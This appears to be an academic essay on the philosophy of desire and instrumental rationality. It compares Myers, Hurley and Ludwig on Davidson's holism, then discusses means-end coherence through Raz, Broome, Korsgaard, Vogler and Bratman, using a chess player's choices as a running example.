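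If the chess player stops believing that she has any reason to develop her skills, she loses that ground for believing that she has reason to win, and her desire to win will typically fade. Myers places the dependence between these two beliefs, not between the desires that follow them. He therefore thinks that Davidson was wrong to write of holism *within* the category of desire, and should have said that the contents of desires typically depend on normative beliefs.

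The summary of Myers's 2012 paper calls his view "holistic" and describes the dependence of desires on normative beliefs as important "though not essential". This allows for cravings, but it also makes the view hard to test. Myers claims only that a person's desires mostly follow her judgements, so a single desire that conflicts with them does not count against his view. A better test would be a compulsive gambler whose strong desires nearly all go against what she thinks she has reason to do. Myers might say that her desires for food, company and an undisturbed night still follow her judgements. If even these did not, he could add, as Davidson would, that we were becoming less able to tell what she wanted.

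Myers also argues that Hurley is in much the same position as he is. If desires depend on one another because they contain beliefs about what is desirable, and those beliefs depend on one another, then Hurley too explains the dependence among desires by a dependence among beliefs. Hurley can answer that the beliefs are parts of the desires, so a dependence among the beliefs is also a dependence among the desires, just as two cars collide when their bumpers do.

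However, this answer works only if the evaluative commitment is part of the desire, which Myers denies. Hurley may not want to call the commitment a belief. He takes from Anscombe the idea that the judgement in a desire is practical, and not just a theoretical judgement with an unusual subject. He adds that a person can always express this judgement by asserting that something is desirable, and that the assertion is true or false. If the commitment is practical, Myers's comparison is less damaging, but Hurley then has to explain how something other than an ordinary belief can be correct in the way that an ordinary belief is.

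### Ludwig: desires with weights

In the book, Myers had argued against the Humean account by imagining how a Humean might explain why he does not seek out weak opponents at chess. The Humean may say that Myers really wants to beat credible opponents. Since Myers could do that by unnerving them, the Humean may add that a desire to be known for fair play restrains him. Myers thinks this is false. He has no inclination to unnerve his opponents, and so needs no restraint, because beating them that way would not require the skills that give him a reason to play.

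Ludwig replies that hardly any modern Humean holds the view that Myers attacks. People have many desires, and these conflict. A desire does not commit anyone to acting on it; only an intention does that. Instead, each desire has a weight, and the weights combine with the agent's beliefs to determine what it would be rational for her to intend. Decision theory gives the rule for combining them. If an action *a* has possible outcomes *O*₁, *O*₂ and so on, its expected value is

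EV(*a*) = P(*O*₁)V(*O*₁) + P(*O*₂)V(*O*₂) + …

where P(*O*₁) is how likely the agent thinks the first outcome is if she does *a*, and V(*O*₁) is the weight of the desire that this outcome would satisfy, or a negative number if it would frustrate one. A rational agent chooses an action with the highest expected value.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chess player values developing her skills at 10 and winning at *w*. Against a weak opponent, she has a 0.9 chance of winning and no chance of developing her skills, so the game has an expected value of 0.9*w*. Against a strong opponent, she has a 0.3 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of developing her skills, so the game has an expected value of 0.3*w* + 6.

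| Value of winning (*w*) | Weak opponent (0.9*w*) | Strong opponent (0.3*w* + 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 18 | 12 |

She should choose weak opponents only when *w* is greater than 10. If winning is worth 5 to her, she does better to play strong opponents, although she would very probably lose. Suppose she comes to care less about her skills, so that developing them is worth only 4. The strong opponent is then worth 1.5 + 2.4, or 3.9, while the weak one is still worth 4.5, so she should switch to the weak one. She wants to win as much as before, but what she should do about winning has changed because another of her desires has changed.

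This is a clear sense in which desires depend on one another, and it needs no judgements about what is good. But the dependence lies in what the desires lead to, since the object of the player's desire to win is the same in every row of the table. Ludwig does not see this as an objection, because he reads Davidson as saying only that desires compete.

Ludwig also lists some more direct constraints among desires that a Humean can accept. A person has to rank her desires and, where two conflict outright, prefer one. Her preferences should be transitive, so that if she prefers skill to victory and victory to money, she prefers skill to money. If she wants something and knows that it requires something else, she should to that extent want the other thing too. There are further constraints if we count intentions among the pro-attitudes, as Davidson did. For example, the philosopher Michael Bratman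 holds that if someone can rationally intend to do each of two things, she can rationally intend to do both. Ludwig admits that it is hard to say whether Davidson meant more than this when he wrote of holism among desires. He adds that Myers is no better placed to take Davidson's words literally, because Myers explains how desires depend on beliefs, not how they depend on one another.

These constraints fit the modest view, which Malpas quotes from Davidson, that holism is mainly a logical constraint. They would not satisfy Hurley, because a person could meet all of them and still have no defence for anything she wanted.

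Decision theory also has more than one way to describe the chess player who gives up weekend tournaments for her children. Suppose she values a win at 5 and a Saturday with her children at 20. If the values simply add up, she still loses something by staying at home, and we might expect her to feel a little regret. But she could instead value a win at 5 on a free weekend and at nothing on a weekend she has promised to her children, in which case she loses nothing by staying at home. Ludwig's simplified version adds up the weights of separate desires, but a Humean can assign values to whole outcomes and so describe both cases.

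The calculation does not show that the Humean account is correct, however. Hurley could say that the numbers reflect how desirable the player takes each thing to be, and Myers could say that they reflect what she thinks she has most reason to do. Ludwig himself notes that one could combine decision theory with the view that desires answer to independent normative beliefs. His own position is Humean because he also denies that preferences rest on such beliefs. He holds that a normative belief that bears on action either expresses a preference or follows from preferences together with beliefs about the world. For example, when someone who wants to taste chicken curry judges that tasting it is good in so far as it is tasting chicken curry, he thinks her judgement only expresses her desire.

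### Whether the regress harms the Humean

Myers accepts that, strictly speaking, only intentions dispose people to act, so he restates his objection in terms of what people are disposed to judge. He says that Ludwig's account still requires the chess player to be disposed to judge that playing weak opponents would have *some* positive expected value, even though she may see no value in it at all.

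The first row of the table contains an answer. If she wants to win only for the sake of her skills, then winning has no value of its own, and giving it one while also counting the skills would count the same thing twice. With *w* at zero, a game against a weak opponent is worth nothing to her. Myers grants that a Humean can say this, but he then asks the same question about the skills. Would she see some value in *anything* that she believed would develop them? He thinks it quite possible that she would not. If the Humean explains this by a further desire that the skills serve, Myers will ask the same question about that desire, and he doubts that Humeans can "outrun the worry forever".

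Suppose the player could become much stronger by memorising thousands of positions, but has no desire to do so. The Humean may say that she wants skill only as a means to understanding the game, which memorising positions wouldn't give her. But she could understand it better by reading a book that explains every idea before she has had a chance to find it for herself, and she doesn't want to do that either. So perhaps she wants to make discoveries at the chessboard. Suppose she wants this only for its own sake.

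The Humean need only say that the player finds some appeal in every course of action that she believes would lead her to make such discoveries, even if other considerations usually outweigh it. This fits how such desires seem to work. If the only chance of an interesting game came at four in the morning, a player who loved discovery would probably feel some temptation to get up. Myers would need a case in which someone has an ultimate desire, believes that a certain action would satisfy it, and finds no appeal in the action, but he does not describe one. The Humean's explanations do come to an end, but this is not a defect, since any account that recognises ultimate ends has to allow for it. The player's beliefs about her reasons must also end somewhere, perhaps with the belief that discovery is worthwhile in itself.

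Describing desires so precisely does make it difficult to say what would count against the Humean account, because the Humean can revise the description of what the player wants whenever she feels no attraction to a means. But Myers faces a similar temptation, since in those cases he can attribute to her a belief that she has no reason to take the means.

The rest of Myers's objection concerns the ultimate desire itself. People's desires do seem to respond to what they think about their reasons, and this has no obvious stopping point. The player might come to think that discoveries at chess are a trivial pastime, and slowly lose her appetite for them. On Myers's straightforward reading, her judgement changed and her desire followed. The Humean has to say that the judgement expressed a desire. This can hardly have been her desire for discovery, which was still strong when she made the judgement.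 Perhaps it was a desire to spend her time on something more serious, or to care less about chess. Ludwig allows for desires about one's own desires, and insists only that nobody can reason her way to giving up a preference without starting from another preference.

So the regress does not refute the Humean. It leads to an ultimate desire, which the two sides disagree about for other reasons. Myers more or less accepts this when he says that the main issue is whether to take the sensitivity of desires to judgement at face value or explain it away. He also admits that he risks arguing in a circle if he rejects the Humean account in order to apply Davidson's triangulation argument to values. He hopes that the whole package, including normative properties that can cause people's attitudes, will seem attractive enough to make his account of desire worth accepting. Someone who finds such properties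 hard to believe in will see their inclusion as a reason to stay with Hume.

### A difficulty for tying desire to belief

Decision theory also creates a problem for some of the Humean's opponents. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) discusses the thesis that a rational agent desires something to the extent that she believes it to be good. David Lewis had formulated this thesis in terms of decision theory and argued that it could not be true.

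To see the difficulty in a simplified case, suppose the chess player thinks there is an even chance that she will become a master and an even chance that becoming one would be good. She regards the two questions as unrelated, so there are four equally likely cases. Suppose also that the cases in which she becomes a master have a value of 1 if this is good and 0 if it is not. The desirability of becoming a master is the average of these two values, which is one half. This matches her degree of belief that it would be good, as the thesis requires.

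Suppose she then learns from someone reliable that she will become a master, or that it would be good to become one, or both. This rules out only the case in which neither is true. It would be good to become a master in two of the three remaining cases, so her belief that it would be good rises to two thirds. But both cases in which she becomes a master remain equally likely, so the desirability of becoming one is still one half. Her desire no longer matches her belief, although she has done nothing irrational.

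Hájek and Pettit look for ways to oppose Hume that avoid this and similar results. One possibility is that what is good depends partly on the agent's state of mind. The sentence "It would be good to become a master" might then be about something slightly different after she learns the news, much as "It is raining here" is about a different place after the speaker moves.

Lewis's argument does not refute Hurley or Myers, since neither claims that the strength of a desire must equal the agent's confidence that its object is good. Hurley says only that someone who wants a thing takes it to be desirable, and Myers says only that a person's desires as a whole tend to follow her beliefs about reasons. But the argument does show that they need something more complicated than Lewis's equation to say how much a change in the player's judgement should alter her desire. Ludwig, by contrast, can say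 exactly how much her desire for skill contributes to her choice.

### What Davidson wrote

Much of the exchange concerns a passage in "Intending" (1978), where Davidson suggests that the natural expression of a desire to improve a stew is a value judgement, such as "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew". He admits he has no short proof that value judgements express desires in the way that "Snow is white" expresses a belief. But he thinks that someone who says honestly that it is desirable for him to stop smoking has some inclination to stop, and will do so if he knows how, nothing prevents him and he has no contrary values or desires. Davidson concludes that value judgements that are "at least implicit" may express all pro-attitudes.

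Ludwig and Hurley both rely on this passage but draw opposite conclusions. Ludwig takes Davidson to mean that a value judgement expresses a desire, as Humeans have always held, while Hurley takes him to mean that the desire already contains the judgement, which the speaker then makes explicit. The comparison with snow seems to favour Hurley slightly. Someone who says "Snow is white" expresses a belief by asserting what she believes. If value judgements express desires in the same way, then to want to improve the stew is to hold that improving it is desirable. Hurley points out that later in the essay Davidson moves from "I want to eat something sweet" to "I hold that my eating something sweet is desirable" with only "that is" between them. A Humean can reply that "hold desirable" is just Davidson's technical phrase for wanting.

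Myers acknowledges that the passage is perhaps the most problematic one for him. If a person can believe he has reason to stop smoking and have no desire to stop, then his honest remark does not guarantee any inclination. Myers prefers to cite "How is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), where Davidson writes that a judgement of value "must be reflected in wants". Myers points out that Davidson did not write that such judgements are *expressions* of wants. A reflection is distinct from the thing reflected, so the phrase suggests two states rather than one. But Davidson also says "must", which is stronger than Myers's claim that desires typically follow judgements, and Hurley cites the same words as evidence of Davidson's internalism. A single verb is probably weak evidence for either reading.

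In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984), Davidson considers a person who wants poverty to be eradicated. We could describe her as accepting the sentence "It would be good if poverty were eradicated", or as wanting the sentence "Poverty is eradicated" to be true. Davidson warns that philosophers who concentrate on the first description tend to make one of two mistakes: they treat desire as a special kind of belief, or they deny that evaluative sentences have cognitive content. Myers reads Davidson as distinguishing normative beliefs from desires. Ludwig replies that Davidson nowhere denies in the lecture that evaluative sentences express desires.

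Ludwig seems right about that, but the warning does not help the Humean either, at least not one who thinks that value judgements cannot be true or false. At the end of the lecture, Davidson says that the simplest view would be to identify wanting a sentence to be true with judging that it would be desirable if it were. He finds it hard to see how the two attitudes could be entirely independent. But judging an act good is not the same as judging that one ought to do it, and for this and other reasons he thinks there is no simple and detailed connection between people's preferences and their value judgements. Here Davidson ties desires to evaluations more closely than Myers does, but describes their connection as less tidy than either Hurley or Ludwig might wish.

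Myers has a stronger argument from Davidson's essays of the 1990s, which apply triangulation to values. Ludwig thinks Davidson's argument in those essays fails, but Myers asks why Davidson would have made it at all if he thought that value judgements merely expressed desires. Myers considers whether Davidson confused triangulation with the implicit bargaining by which, according to Gilbert Harman, people arrive at shared values. He dismisses this as absurd, because Davidson's speakers are trying to get an independent truth right and bargainers are not.

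The later essays make it hard to believe that Davidson was thoroughly Humean, though he may not have given up the Humean account by then, because philosophers sometimes hold inconsistent views. Myers does not claim that Davidson was consistent from the start. In the summary of "Holism in Action" (2017), he says that Davidson's theory of action, as Davidson often presented it, faces fatal difficulties, and that a different interpretation comes closer to what Davidson really meant. In his reply to Ludwig, he describes Davidson as gradually coming to understand better what was wrong with the Humean account.

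Hurley's reading fits these texts best overall. It accommodates the passage in "Intending" more easily than Myers's does, and the later claims about objective value more easily than Ludwig's. It also lets us take what Davidson said about holism among desires at face value. The main evidence against it is Davidson's example of a man who wants to drink a can of paint.

### The yen for paint

In Davidson's example, a man wants to drink paint but never believes that it would be worth doing. If every desire contains a judgement that its object is desirable, he must still find something desirable about drinking it. Myers takes the example to show that Davidson allowed for desires without this judgement. He adds that he knows of no place where Davidson later stopped counting such states as pro-attitudes.

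The example could also be read as saying that the man believes drinking the paint would not be worth it *on the whole*, but still sees something to be said for it. Myers admits in a footnote that the context might suggest this weaker reading. But he asks why Davidson would then have chosen such a peculiar example, when a man who wants a third glass of wine would have done just as well.

The weaker reading is better supported than Myers allows. It fits Davidson's remark, in the same 1963 paper, that anyone who acts for a reason has at least an anaemic justification. Hurley also notes that Davidson cites Anscombe's claim about desirability characterisations with approval in that paper. Davidson may have chosen the paint example to show how little an agent needs to see in an action to have a reason for it. The example would then show how minimal an evaluative commitment can be, not that a desire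 can lack such a commitment.

Even if this is right, Hurley still has a difficulty. He explains the dependence among desires by the way people defend one thing they want by citing another. If pressed, the man may say that there is something about the colour, or that he wants to know what it would be like, but he cites no other end that drinking the paint would serve. Whatever commitment his yen contains does not seem to depend on his other commitments, and a good argument about the dangers of paint would probably not extinguish it. At most, then, Hurley has explained why desires depend on one another when people are prepared to defend them.

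Ludwig has the least trouble with the paint example. He can treat the yen as a desire with a certain weight, which the man's desire to stay healthy outweighs for most of his life but not on the day he drinks the paint. If Davidson thought that a value judgement could express every desire, Ludwig can supply one here too, namely that drinking the paint is good in so far as it is drinking the paint. This judgement adds nothing to the desire, and a Humean would not expect it to. But Ludwig has to treat the man's conviction that the drink would not be worth it as an expression of his other preferences. If those preferences outweighed the yen when he drank the paint, it is hard to see why he drank it. Ludwig's account describes how desires combine in an ideally rational agent, which this man is not.

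Myers has to explain how a desire that a person never thinks he has any reason to satisfy can belong to a system that aims to get reasons right. He replies that anyone who believes in weakness of will faces a similar question. He also holds that even a desire formed entirely against the agent's better judgement commits the agent, in a sense, to the desirability of its object, because the desire shares the aim of the system it belongs to. This brings him surprisingly close to Hurley. If the yen for paint commits the man to the desirability of drinking it, Myers and Hurley disagree only about whether the commitment comes from that desire by itself or from its place among the others.

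Hurley suggests in a footnote that one need not choose between individual and systemic aims. A person might normally see some good in each thing she wants, and her desires as a whole might also tend to change as her view of her reasons changes. Myers concedes that there is room for debate about what desires are and what Davidson thought they were, and that he would have to do more work to establish his own view. Someone who accepted Hurley's suggestion could still agree with Myers about the paint, and say that this man, unusually, sees nothing good in what he wants.

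## Whether reasoning about means must answer to ultimate ends

Suppose that the man with a yen to drink paint has given in. He has no paint in the house, and the shop closes at six. It seems natural to tell him to hurry, but he believes that drinking the paint isn't worth it, and if he is right, it is hard to see what reason he has to run to the shop. Anyone who tells him to hurry takes his goal as given and considers only how to reach it. A secretary who books a flight for her employer does much the same, and nobody expects her to ask whether his trip is worth making. It is less clear whether people can treat their own goals this way when they choose a means, or whether the choice is only as good as the ends behind it.

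### Means-end coherence

Philosophers usually approach this question through *means-end coherence*, the requirement that if you intend an end E and believe that M is necessary for E, you intend M. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a certain car. She knows she cannot buy it without making an offer, but she says she has no intention of ever making one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is a good buy.

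The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several cases that fall outside the requirement. Someone who intends to go to Alaska, and believes that a flight would get her there, can refuse to fly because she would rather go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth has to intend to use her instruments, but she does not have to intend the pain she knows she will cause. A new doctoral student who intends to get her degree need not yet intend to file the final paperwork, since she can trust herself to do it when the time comes. On a more careful version of the requirement, therefore, a person is incoherent if she intends E, believes that she will achieve E only if she now intends M, and does not intend M.

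In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), a reply to his critics, Raz argues that even this is too strict. A man may intend to retire to the seaside in twenty years and give up the idea after ten, never having intended any means to it, without ever having been irrational. A smoker may believe that he can quit only by stopping completely and at once, and still be working up the resolve to do it. He has the end and knows the means, but Raz thinks he isn't irrational yet, because it can be sensible to build up resolve first.

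### Scope and bootstrapping

There are two ways to understand the requirement, which differ in how much the word "ought" governs. In its *narrow-scope* form, it says that

if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then you ought to intend M.

In its *wide-scope* form, it says that

you ought (to intend M, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E).

The narrow and wide forms of the requirement have different consequences. In the narrow form, anyone who intends E and believes that M is necessary for E ought to intend M. In the wide form, she ought only to avoid intending E and believing that M is necessary while not intending M. She can do this by intending M, giving up E or giving up the belief.

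The difference between the narrow-scope and wide-scope requirements matters when the end is bad. In the encyclopedia's example, a politician intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The narrow-scope requirement implies that he ought to intend to kill his rival. It seems absurd that his intention to stay in power could by itself create a reason for murder, a problem philosophers call *bootstrapping*. The wide-scope form, which the British philosopher John Broome defended in "Normative Requirements" (1999), avoids the simplest version of this problem. It requires only that the politician give up his ambition, give up his belief, or intend the murder, so he can satisfy it by deciding to retire.

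Raz doubts that the wide-scope form avoids the conclusion that the politician has a reason to intend the murder. He argues that if someone has a reason to do one thing or another, doing either will satisfy the reason, so she has a reason to do each of them. On this argument, since the politician has a reason to either give up power or intend the murder, he has a reason to intend the murder.

Broome answered with an example. You have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could avoid it by eating the meal in front of you or by killing yourself. It does not follow that you have any reason to kill yourself. Raz accepts that it sounds wrong to say you do, but suggests this is only because people take "a reason" to mean a fairly weighty one. He asks us to imagine someone whose only reason to stay alive is to water a flower this evening, when the flower will be dead in a couple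 of days whatever he does. Raz thinks it is less clear that this person has no reason at all to escape hunger by dying. The reply is ingenious, but most people will find it hard to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* points out that it also weakens his objection, because a defender of the wide-scope form can now say that the politician does have a reason to intend the murder, but one far too weak to matter.

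The same supplement describes a second difficulty. Suppose that the politician cannot give up his ambition or his belief, so he can be coherent only by intending the murder. If people ought to be coherent, and ought to do whatever is necessary for doing what they ought, then he ought to intend it. Bratman replies that people have a reason to be coherent only because they have a reason to govern themselves, and that a man who can't revise his ambition isn't governing himself in this matter. John Brunero objects that the politician might not know that his ambition is fixed. He might reflect carefully and then decide on the means, which looks very much like self-government.

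Another way to avoid bootstrapping is to separate coherence from what people ought to do, as in the case of the jealous poisoner who threw away the harmless powder. According to Raz, Broome later gave up the claim that people ought to intend the means to their ends, and spoke only of what rationality requires. A narrow-scope theorist can likewise say that rationality requires the politician to intend the means, without claiming that the politician ought to.

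### A ticket to Leeds

The chess player's case can be extended to a longer chain than the single end and means considered so far. She wants to improve her chess (G), so she has decided to play in a strong tournament in Leeds (S), and she cannot get there unless she buys a train ticket (M). She then learns that her son will have an operation that weekend. She also wants to look after her children (H), and concludes that she ought to stay at home. In Davidson's terms, her judgement in favour of playing was only prima facie, and H has defeated the case for S. But she still intends to play, and the cheap tickets go off sale tonight.

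Under the narrow-scope requirement, she must intend to buy the ticket. The operation makes no difference, because the requirement connects only S and M. If "required" means "ought", she ought to buy a ticket to a tournament she ought not to play in. Under the wide-scope requirement, she must buy the ticket, withdraw, or stop believing she needs a ticket.

| What she does | Narrow scope | Wide scope | Her reasons, given H |
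|---|---|---|---|
| Still intends to play and buys the ticket | Satisfies it | Satisfies it | Oppose this |
| Still intends to play but does not buy it | Violates it | Violates it | Oppose intending to play |
| Withdraws and does not buy it | It no longer applies | Satisfies it | Support this |
| Persuades herself that she needs no ticket | It no longer applies | Satisfies it | Oppose this |

Neither form requires her to withdraw. The wide-scope form allows her to, but it also counts the last row as a way of complying, although giving up a well-founded belief about trains is an odd way to become more rational. To explain why she should withdraw, we have to mention H. One could do this with a further requirement of coherence, since she intends to go while believing that she ought to stay at home. The encyclopedia describes a similar case, of a man who wants above all to be healthy but lights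 a cigarette out of habit. He is *locally* coherent, because lighting it fits his intention to smoke, but not *globally* coherent, because that intention conflicts with what he most wants.

If she withdraws, she can still aim to improve, because there are other tournaments. But suppose she wants to earn a title this year and Leeds is her last chance. Once she decides not to buy the ticket, she can't coherently keep intending to earn the title. Rejecting a means can therefore require her to give up an end. The encyclopedia gives another example, in which a college can improve its policies only if someone kills the old don who vetoes every change. The sensible conclusion is that the college ought not to improve its policies if that requires killing him, rather than that he ought to die.

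Someone can also go wrong in pursuing a sub-goal even when no other end interferes. The encyclopedia borrows an example from Ryan Millsap about a person who wants to bake a loaf and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a giant loaf would achieve the sub-goal of baking a loaf, but it would use up all the flour and leave none for the cake. If she considered only how to bake a loaf, she could choose a means that defeats the end for which she wanted the loaf.

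These cases show that a choice of means has to fit both the further ends it serves and the agent's other ends. Lawrence (2004), in *Reason, Intention, and Choice*, thinks that whether the choice is correct also depends on ends the agent should have but doesn't. This would explain why the bear would be wrong to kill a neighbour he cares nothing about.

### Why a means might need a worthwhile end

The philosopher Warren Quinn argued in "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993) that a mere disposition gives nobody a reason to act. He imagined a man who turns on radios whenever he sees that they are off. The man is in a state that makes him do this, but he doesn't want to hear music or the news, or to escape the silence. Quinn thought that this state gave the man no reason to turn the radios on. If he has no reason to turn on a radio, it is hard to see how he could have a reason to cross the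 room to one, or to go out and buy batteries for it. The example challenges the Humean account of pro-attitudes, on which a desire is fundamentally a disposition of this kind.

A Humean could borrow Raz's point about lunch and say that the man does have a reason, but one so trivial that it sounds silly to mention. Another of the encyclopedia's examples tests this reply. A doctor has given a patient a drug that will relieve his pain, and could add a second drug that would combine with the first and relieve the pain in a slightly different way. There seems to be no point in giving the second drug, however cheap it is, which suggests that the doctor has no reason to give it, rather than a weak reason outweighed by the cost. Similarly, even if the man is bored and the radio is within reach, there seems to be nothing to be said for turning it on. The Humean can add that silent radios annoy the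 man, or that he enjoys the click, and most real desires do come with feelings like these. But this seems to introduce something good about turning on the radio, which is what Quinn thought was missing.

Raz gives a more systematic account of how reasons pass from ends to means. He holds that someone who has an undefeated reason to do something has a reason to follow any one of the plans open to her that would make it possible. He calls this the *facilitative principle*. It doesn't refer to the person's goals. In Raz's example, Annabel cares only about her career and not about her two-year-old child. She still has a reason to feed the child, and it would make no sense to deny that she therefore has a reason to buy the food. But a would-be murderer can't give himself a reason to buy poison by making someone's death his goal.

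The principle also implies that once H has defeated the case for playing in Leeds, the player has no reason to buy the train ticket, even though the tournament is still good for her chess. Raz describes a similar case, in which someone can see only one of three good films tonight and has better reason to see either of the first two than the third. The third film is still worth seeing, but she has no reason to buy a ticket for it, because other reasons have defeated the reason for going.

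Even an undefeated reason to pursue an end may not give an equally strong reason to take the necessary means. Professor Procrastinate, a character invented by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, is the best person to review a book, and he can't review it without accepting the invitation. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. An equally qualified colleague who always meets deadlines seems to have a much stronger reason to accept, although accepting is equally necessary for both.

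If ends do not create reasons, something else must explain what is wrong with the woman who won't make an offer for the car. Raz says she is not functioning properly as an agent. People who can't stick to a decision, or who dither until the chance has gone, are less effective whatever they are trying to do. He adds that the same failings can affect which ends people adopt. A teacher who believes he ought to care about his teaching, but can't bring himself to, shows the same weakness as one who does care but never comments on his students' essays. Raz concludes that "instrumental rationality" is a myth, in the sense that no special standard governs the step from ends to means.

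R. Jay Wallace had offered a different explanation. As Raz reports it, someone who intends to do one thing, and knows she does not intend a second thing it requires, has inconsistent beliefs. She believes that the first is possible, that it is possible only if she intends the second, and that she doesn't intend the second. Raz replies that this mistake is fairly harmless, because a false belief that something is possible usually does damage by leading people to waste effort on it, and this person makes no effort. Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, agrees that taking the means to one's ends is part of functioning well, but denies that this accounts for the full force of the requirement.

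Raz allows that having an end can change what someone has reason to do. If a man is running a marathon every day in August, the run on the 20th matters a great deal to him, whereas for most people it would only be a chance to find out what a marathon feels like. But the end can have this effect only if it was worth adopting. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, took Raz to be claiming that no reasons are instrumental in any way that has to do with ends. Raz replied that worthwhile ends can affect people's reasons, though merely having an end never provides a reason.

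### Korsgaard's argument

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) argues that a person can be required to take the means to her ends only if there are also ends she is required to have. She begins by rejecting two familiar accounts of the requirement to take the means.

The first, empiricist account, which philosophers usually trace to Hume, implies that people's desires settle their ends. If a person's end is simply whatever she most wants, then failing to take the means only shows that she wanted something else more. She can't violate the requirement to take the means to her ends, so it can't guide her either. The second, rationalist account treats the requirement as a truth that people can recognise. Korsgaard objects that this doesn't explain why recognising the truth would move anyone to act on it. The encyclopedia describes a related puzzle about someone who never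 takes the means to her ends. Adopting the further end of being instrumentally rational won't help her, because she won't take the means to that end either.

*Against All Reason*, which is sceptical of the requirement, sets a similar pair of tests. A genuine norm of this kind must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that they are able to violate. It concludes that some interpretations of the requirement pass the first test and others pass the second, but none passes both.

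Korsgaard thinks that people bind themselves. As Wallace (2001) summarises her view, choosing an end commits a person to a principle about what counts as a reason for pursuing it, and this in turn commits them both to taking the necessary means and to the moral law as Kant understood it. The argument that the requirement cannot stand alone runs roughly as follows. If nothing counted against dropping an end, the woman with the car could drop hers whenever the means became unwelcome, and nothing would distinguish failing to take the means from changing her mind. So something must hold her to the end, and Korsgaard thinks that only a principle about which ends to have could do this.

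The last step seems too strong. The wide-scope requirement rules out the combination of attitudes held by a woman who says that she is going to buy the car and will never make an offer, but not the attitudes of one who says "I've decided not to buy it after all." We can see this without knowing whether either woman is required to buy a car. Korsgaard may well be right that to have an end, people must treat it as having some claim on them. Raz similarly writes that having an end involves believing it to be worth having, at least other things being equal. But this belief can be false, and even a false belief would explain why the first woman feels that she must either make the offer or give up the car.

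### The vicious agent

The classic alternative is Hume's view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that a passion is unreasonable only in so far as a false judgement accompanies it, for instance when someone chooses means that will not work. Once she sees her mistake, she stops wanting those means without a struggle. Her ultimate ends cannot be criticised in this way, and Hume notoriously said that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger.

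If Hume is right, choosing a means raises only questions of fact, and there is nothing about an ultimate end for the choice to answer to except whether the means will achieve it. But this does not give us means-end coherence as a *requirement*. Someone who knows the means, has no false beliefs and still doesn't take them has made no mistake that Hume's account would count as a failure of reason. (Philosophers often credit Hume with the view that instrumental rationality is all of practical rationality, but *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites work by Geoffrey Sayre-McCord that casts doubt on this.)

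Many philosophers go further than Hume and hold that people have a reason to take the means to their goals. According to Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, a person has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if, and because, it promotes one of her goals. If I want to stay dry, I have an instrumental reason to put up my umbrella, unless it is full of holes. Sharadin thinks almost everyone accepts some view of this kind. It implies that a poisoner has an instrumental reason to buy poison, which Raz denies.

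This disagreement is partly about the word "reason", since both sides can agree that poison would serve the poisoner's goal and that he ought not to buy it. But they also disagree about the train ticket. If a friend offers the chess player a free ticket to Leeds after her son's operation has settled that she will stay at home, and she still has the goal of playing, Sharadin's principle implies that she has some reason to take it. Raz would say she has none, unless she thinks she might have been wrong about staying at home. Most people in her position would probably decline the ticket without weighing it up, which slightly favours Raz.

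Candace Vogler gives a more ambitious defence of means-end order in *Reasonably Vicious* (2002). She takes from Anscombe the idea that someone who acts for a reason does one thing in order to do another, or as part of doing it, and she calls this order *calculative*. It covers wholes and parts as well as causes and effects, as a passage quoted in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* makes clear. Vogler argues that this order is a standard in its own right and that a vicious person can meet it. A swindler might befriend a lonely widow to get her savings, remembering her birthday, never mentioning money in the first year, and letting her win at cards. If we call him irrational, we should be able to identify his mistake, and there may not be one. In Anscombe's terms, his reasoning can be valid even though its end makes it unsound.

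Vogler seems to be right that wickedness needn't involve confused reasoning. Aristotle allowed for this with what he called cleverness, the ability to find whatever leads to a proposed target, which he thought admirable only when the target was noble. But the swindler still can't take his sub-goals as given. Suppose he also wants to keep his daughter's respect, and the widow turns out to be her old teacher. If he carries on regardless, we can criticise him on the basis of his own ends. Vogler's standard exempts him only from having good ends, so to meet it throughout his life he has to keep track of what each scheme is for and what else it puts at risk.

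*The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* denies that the order of practical reasoning is always calculative. Suppose I intend to respect your privacy, and therefore knock before I come in. Knocking is what respecting your privacy amounts to on this occasion, not a way to produce a state of affairs in which your privacy is respected. Someone who wanted only to avoid being caught snooping might knock too, but she would see no reason to knock when you were away for the week. In cases like this, an agent has to understand what is worth respecting to work out what to do, so no one could leave the choice of means to an assistant who didn't know the point of the end.

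Lawrence describes a man who decides, against his better judgement and with some shame, to go after an ice cream, which he can get only if he finds a colleague. If he is then too lazy to look for the colleague, he seems open to a further criticism. As Lawrence jokes about himself, he "can't even be akratic effectively", where "akratic" means weak-willed. Yet Lawrence doubts that the man's decision gives him a reason to look for the colleague, since he had no reason to make it. The same applies to the paint drinker who dawdles and finds the shop shut. He was ineffective, and someone who told him to hurry would have been right that he was about to be, but it does not follow that he had a reason to hurry.

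### Why people leave settled plans alone

Even if a means must fit all of an agent's other ends, she cannot think about all of them whenever she buys a ticket. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention, and need to coordinate with one another and with their own future actions. They cope by settling some matters in advance and filling in the details later. A settled plan gives the agent further problems to solve, such as how to get to Leeds. It also filters out options that conflict with it. Once the chess player has arranged to spend Saturday at the hospital, she can turn down a lunch invitation for that day without weighing it against the hospital visit.

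An intention is useful as a filter only if it stays in place for a while. Bratman therefore thinks that rational agents have habits of not reconsidering their intentions unless something calls them into question. In a passage that Raz quotes, Bratman says that we assess an agent's rationality by the processes behind her intention and the habits and dispositions they show. A good habit can sometimes have a bad result. The player might have enjoyed the lunch more than she expected, but she was still reasonable not to reopen the question.

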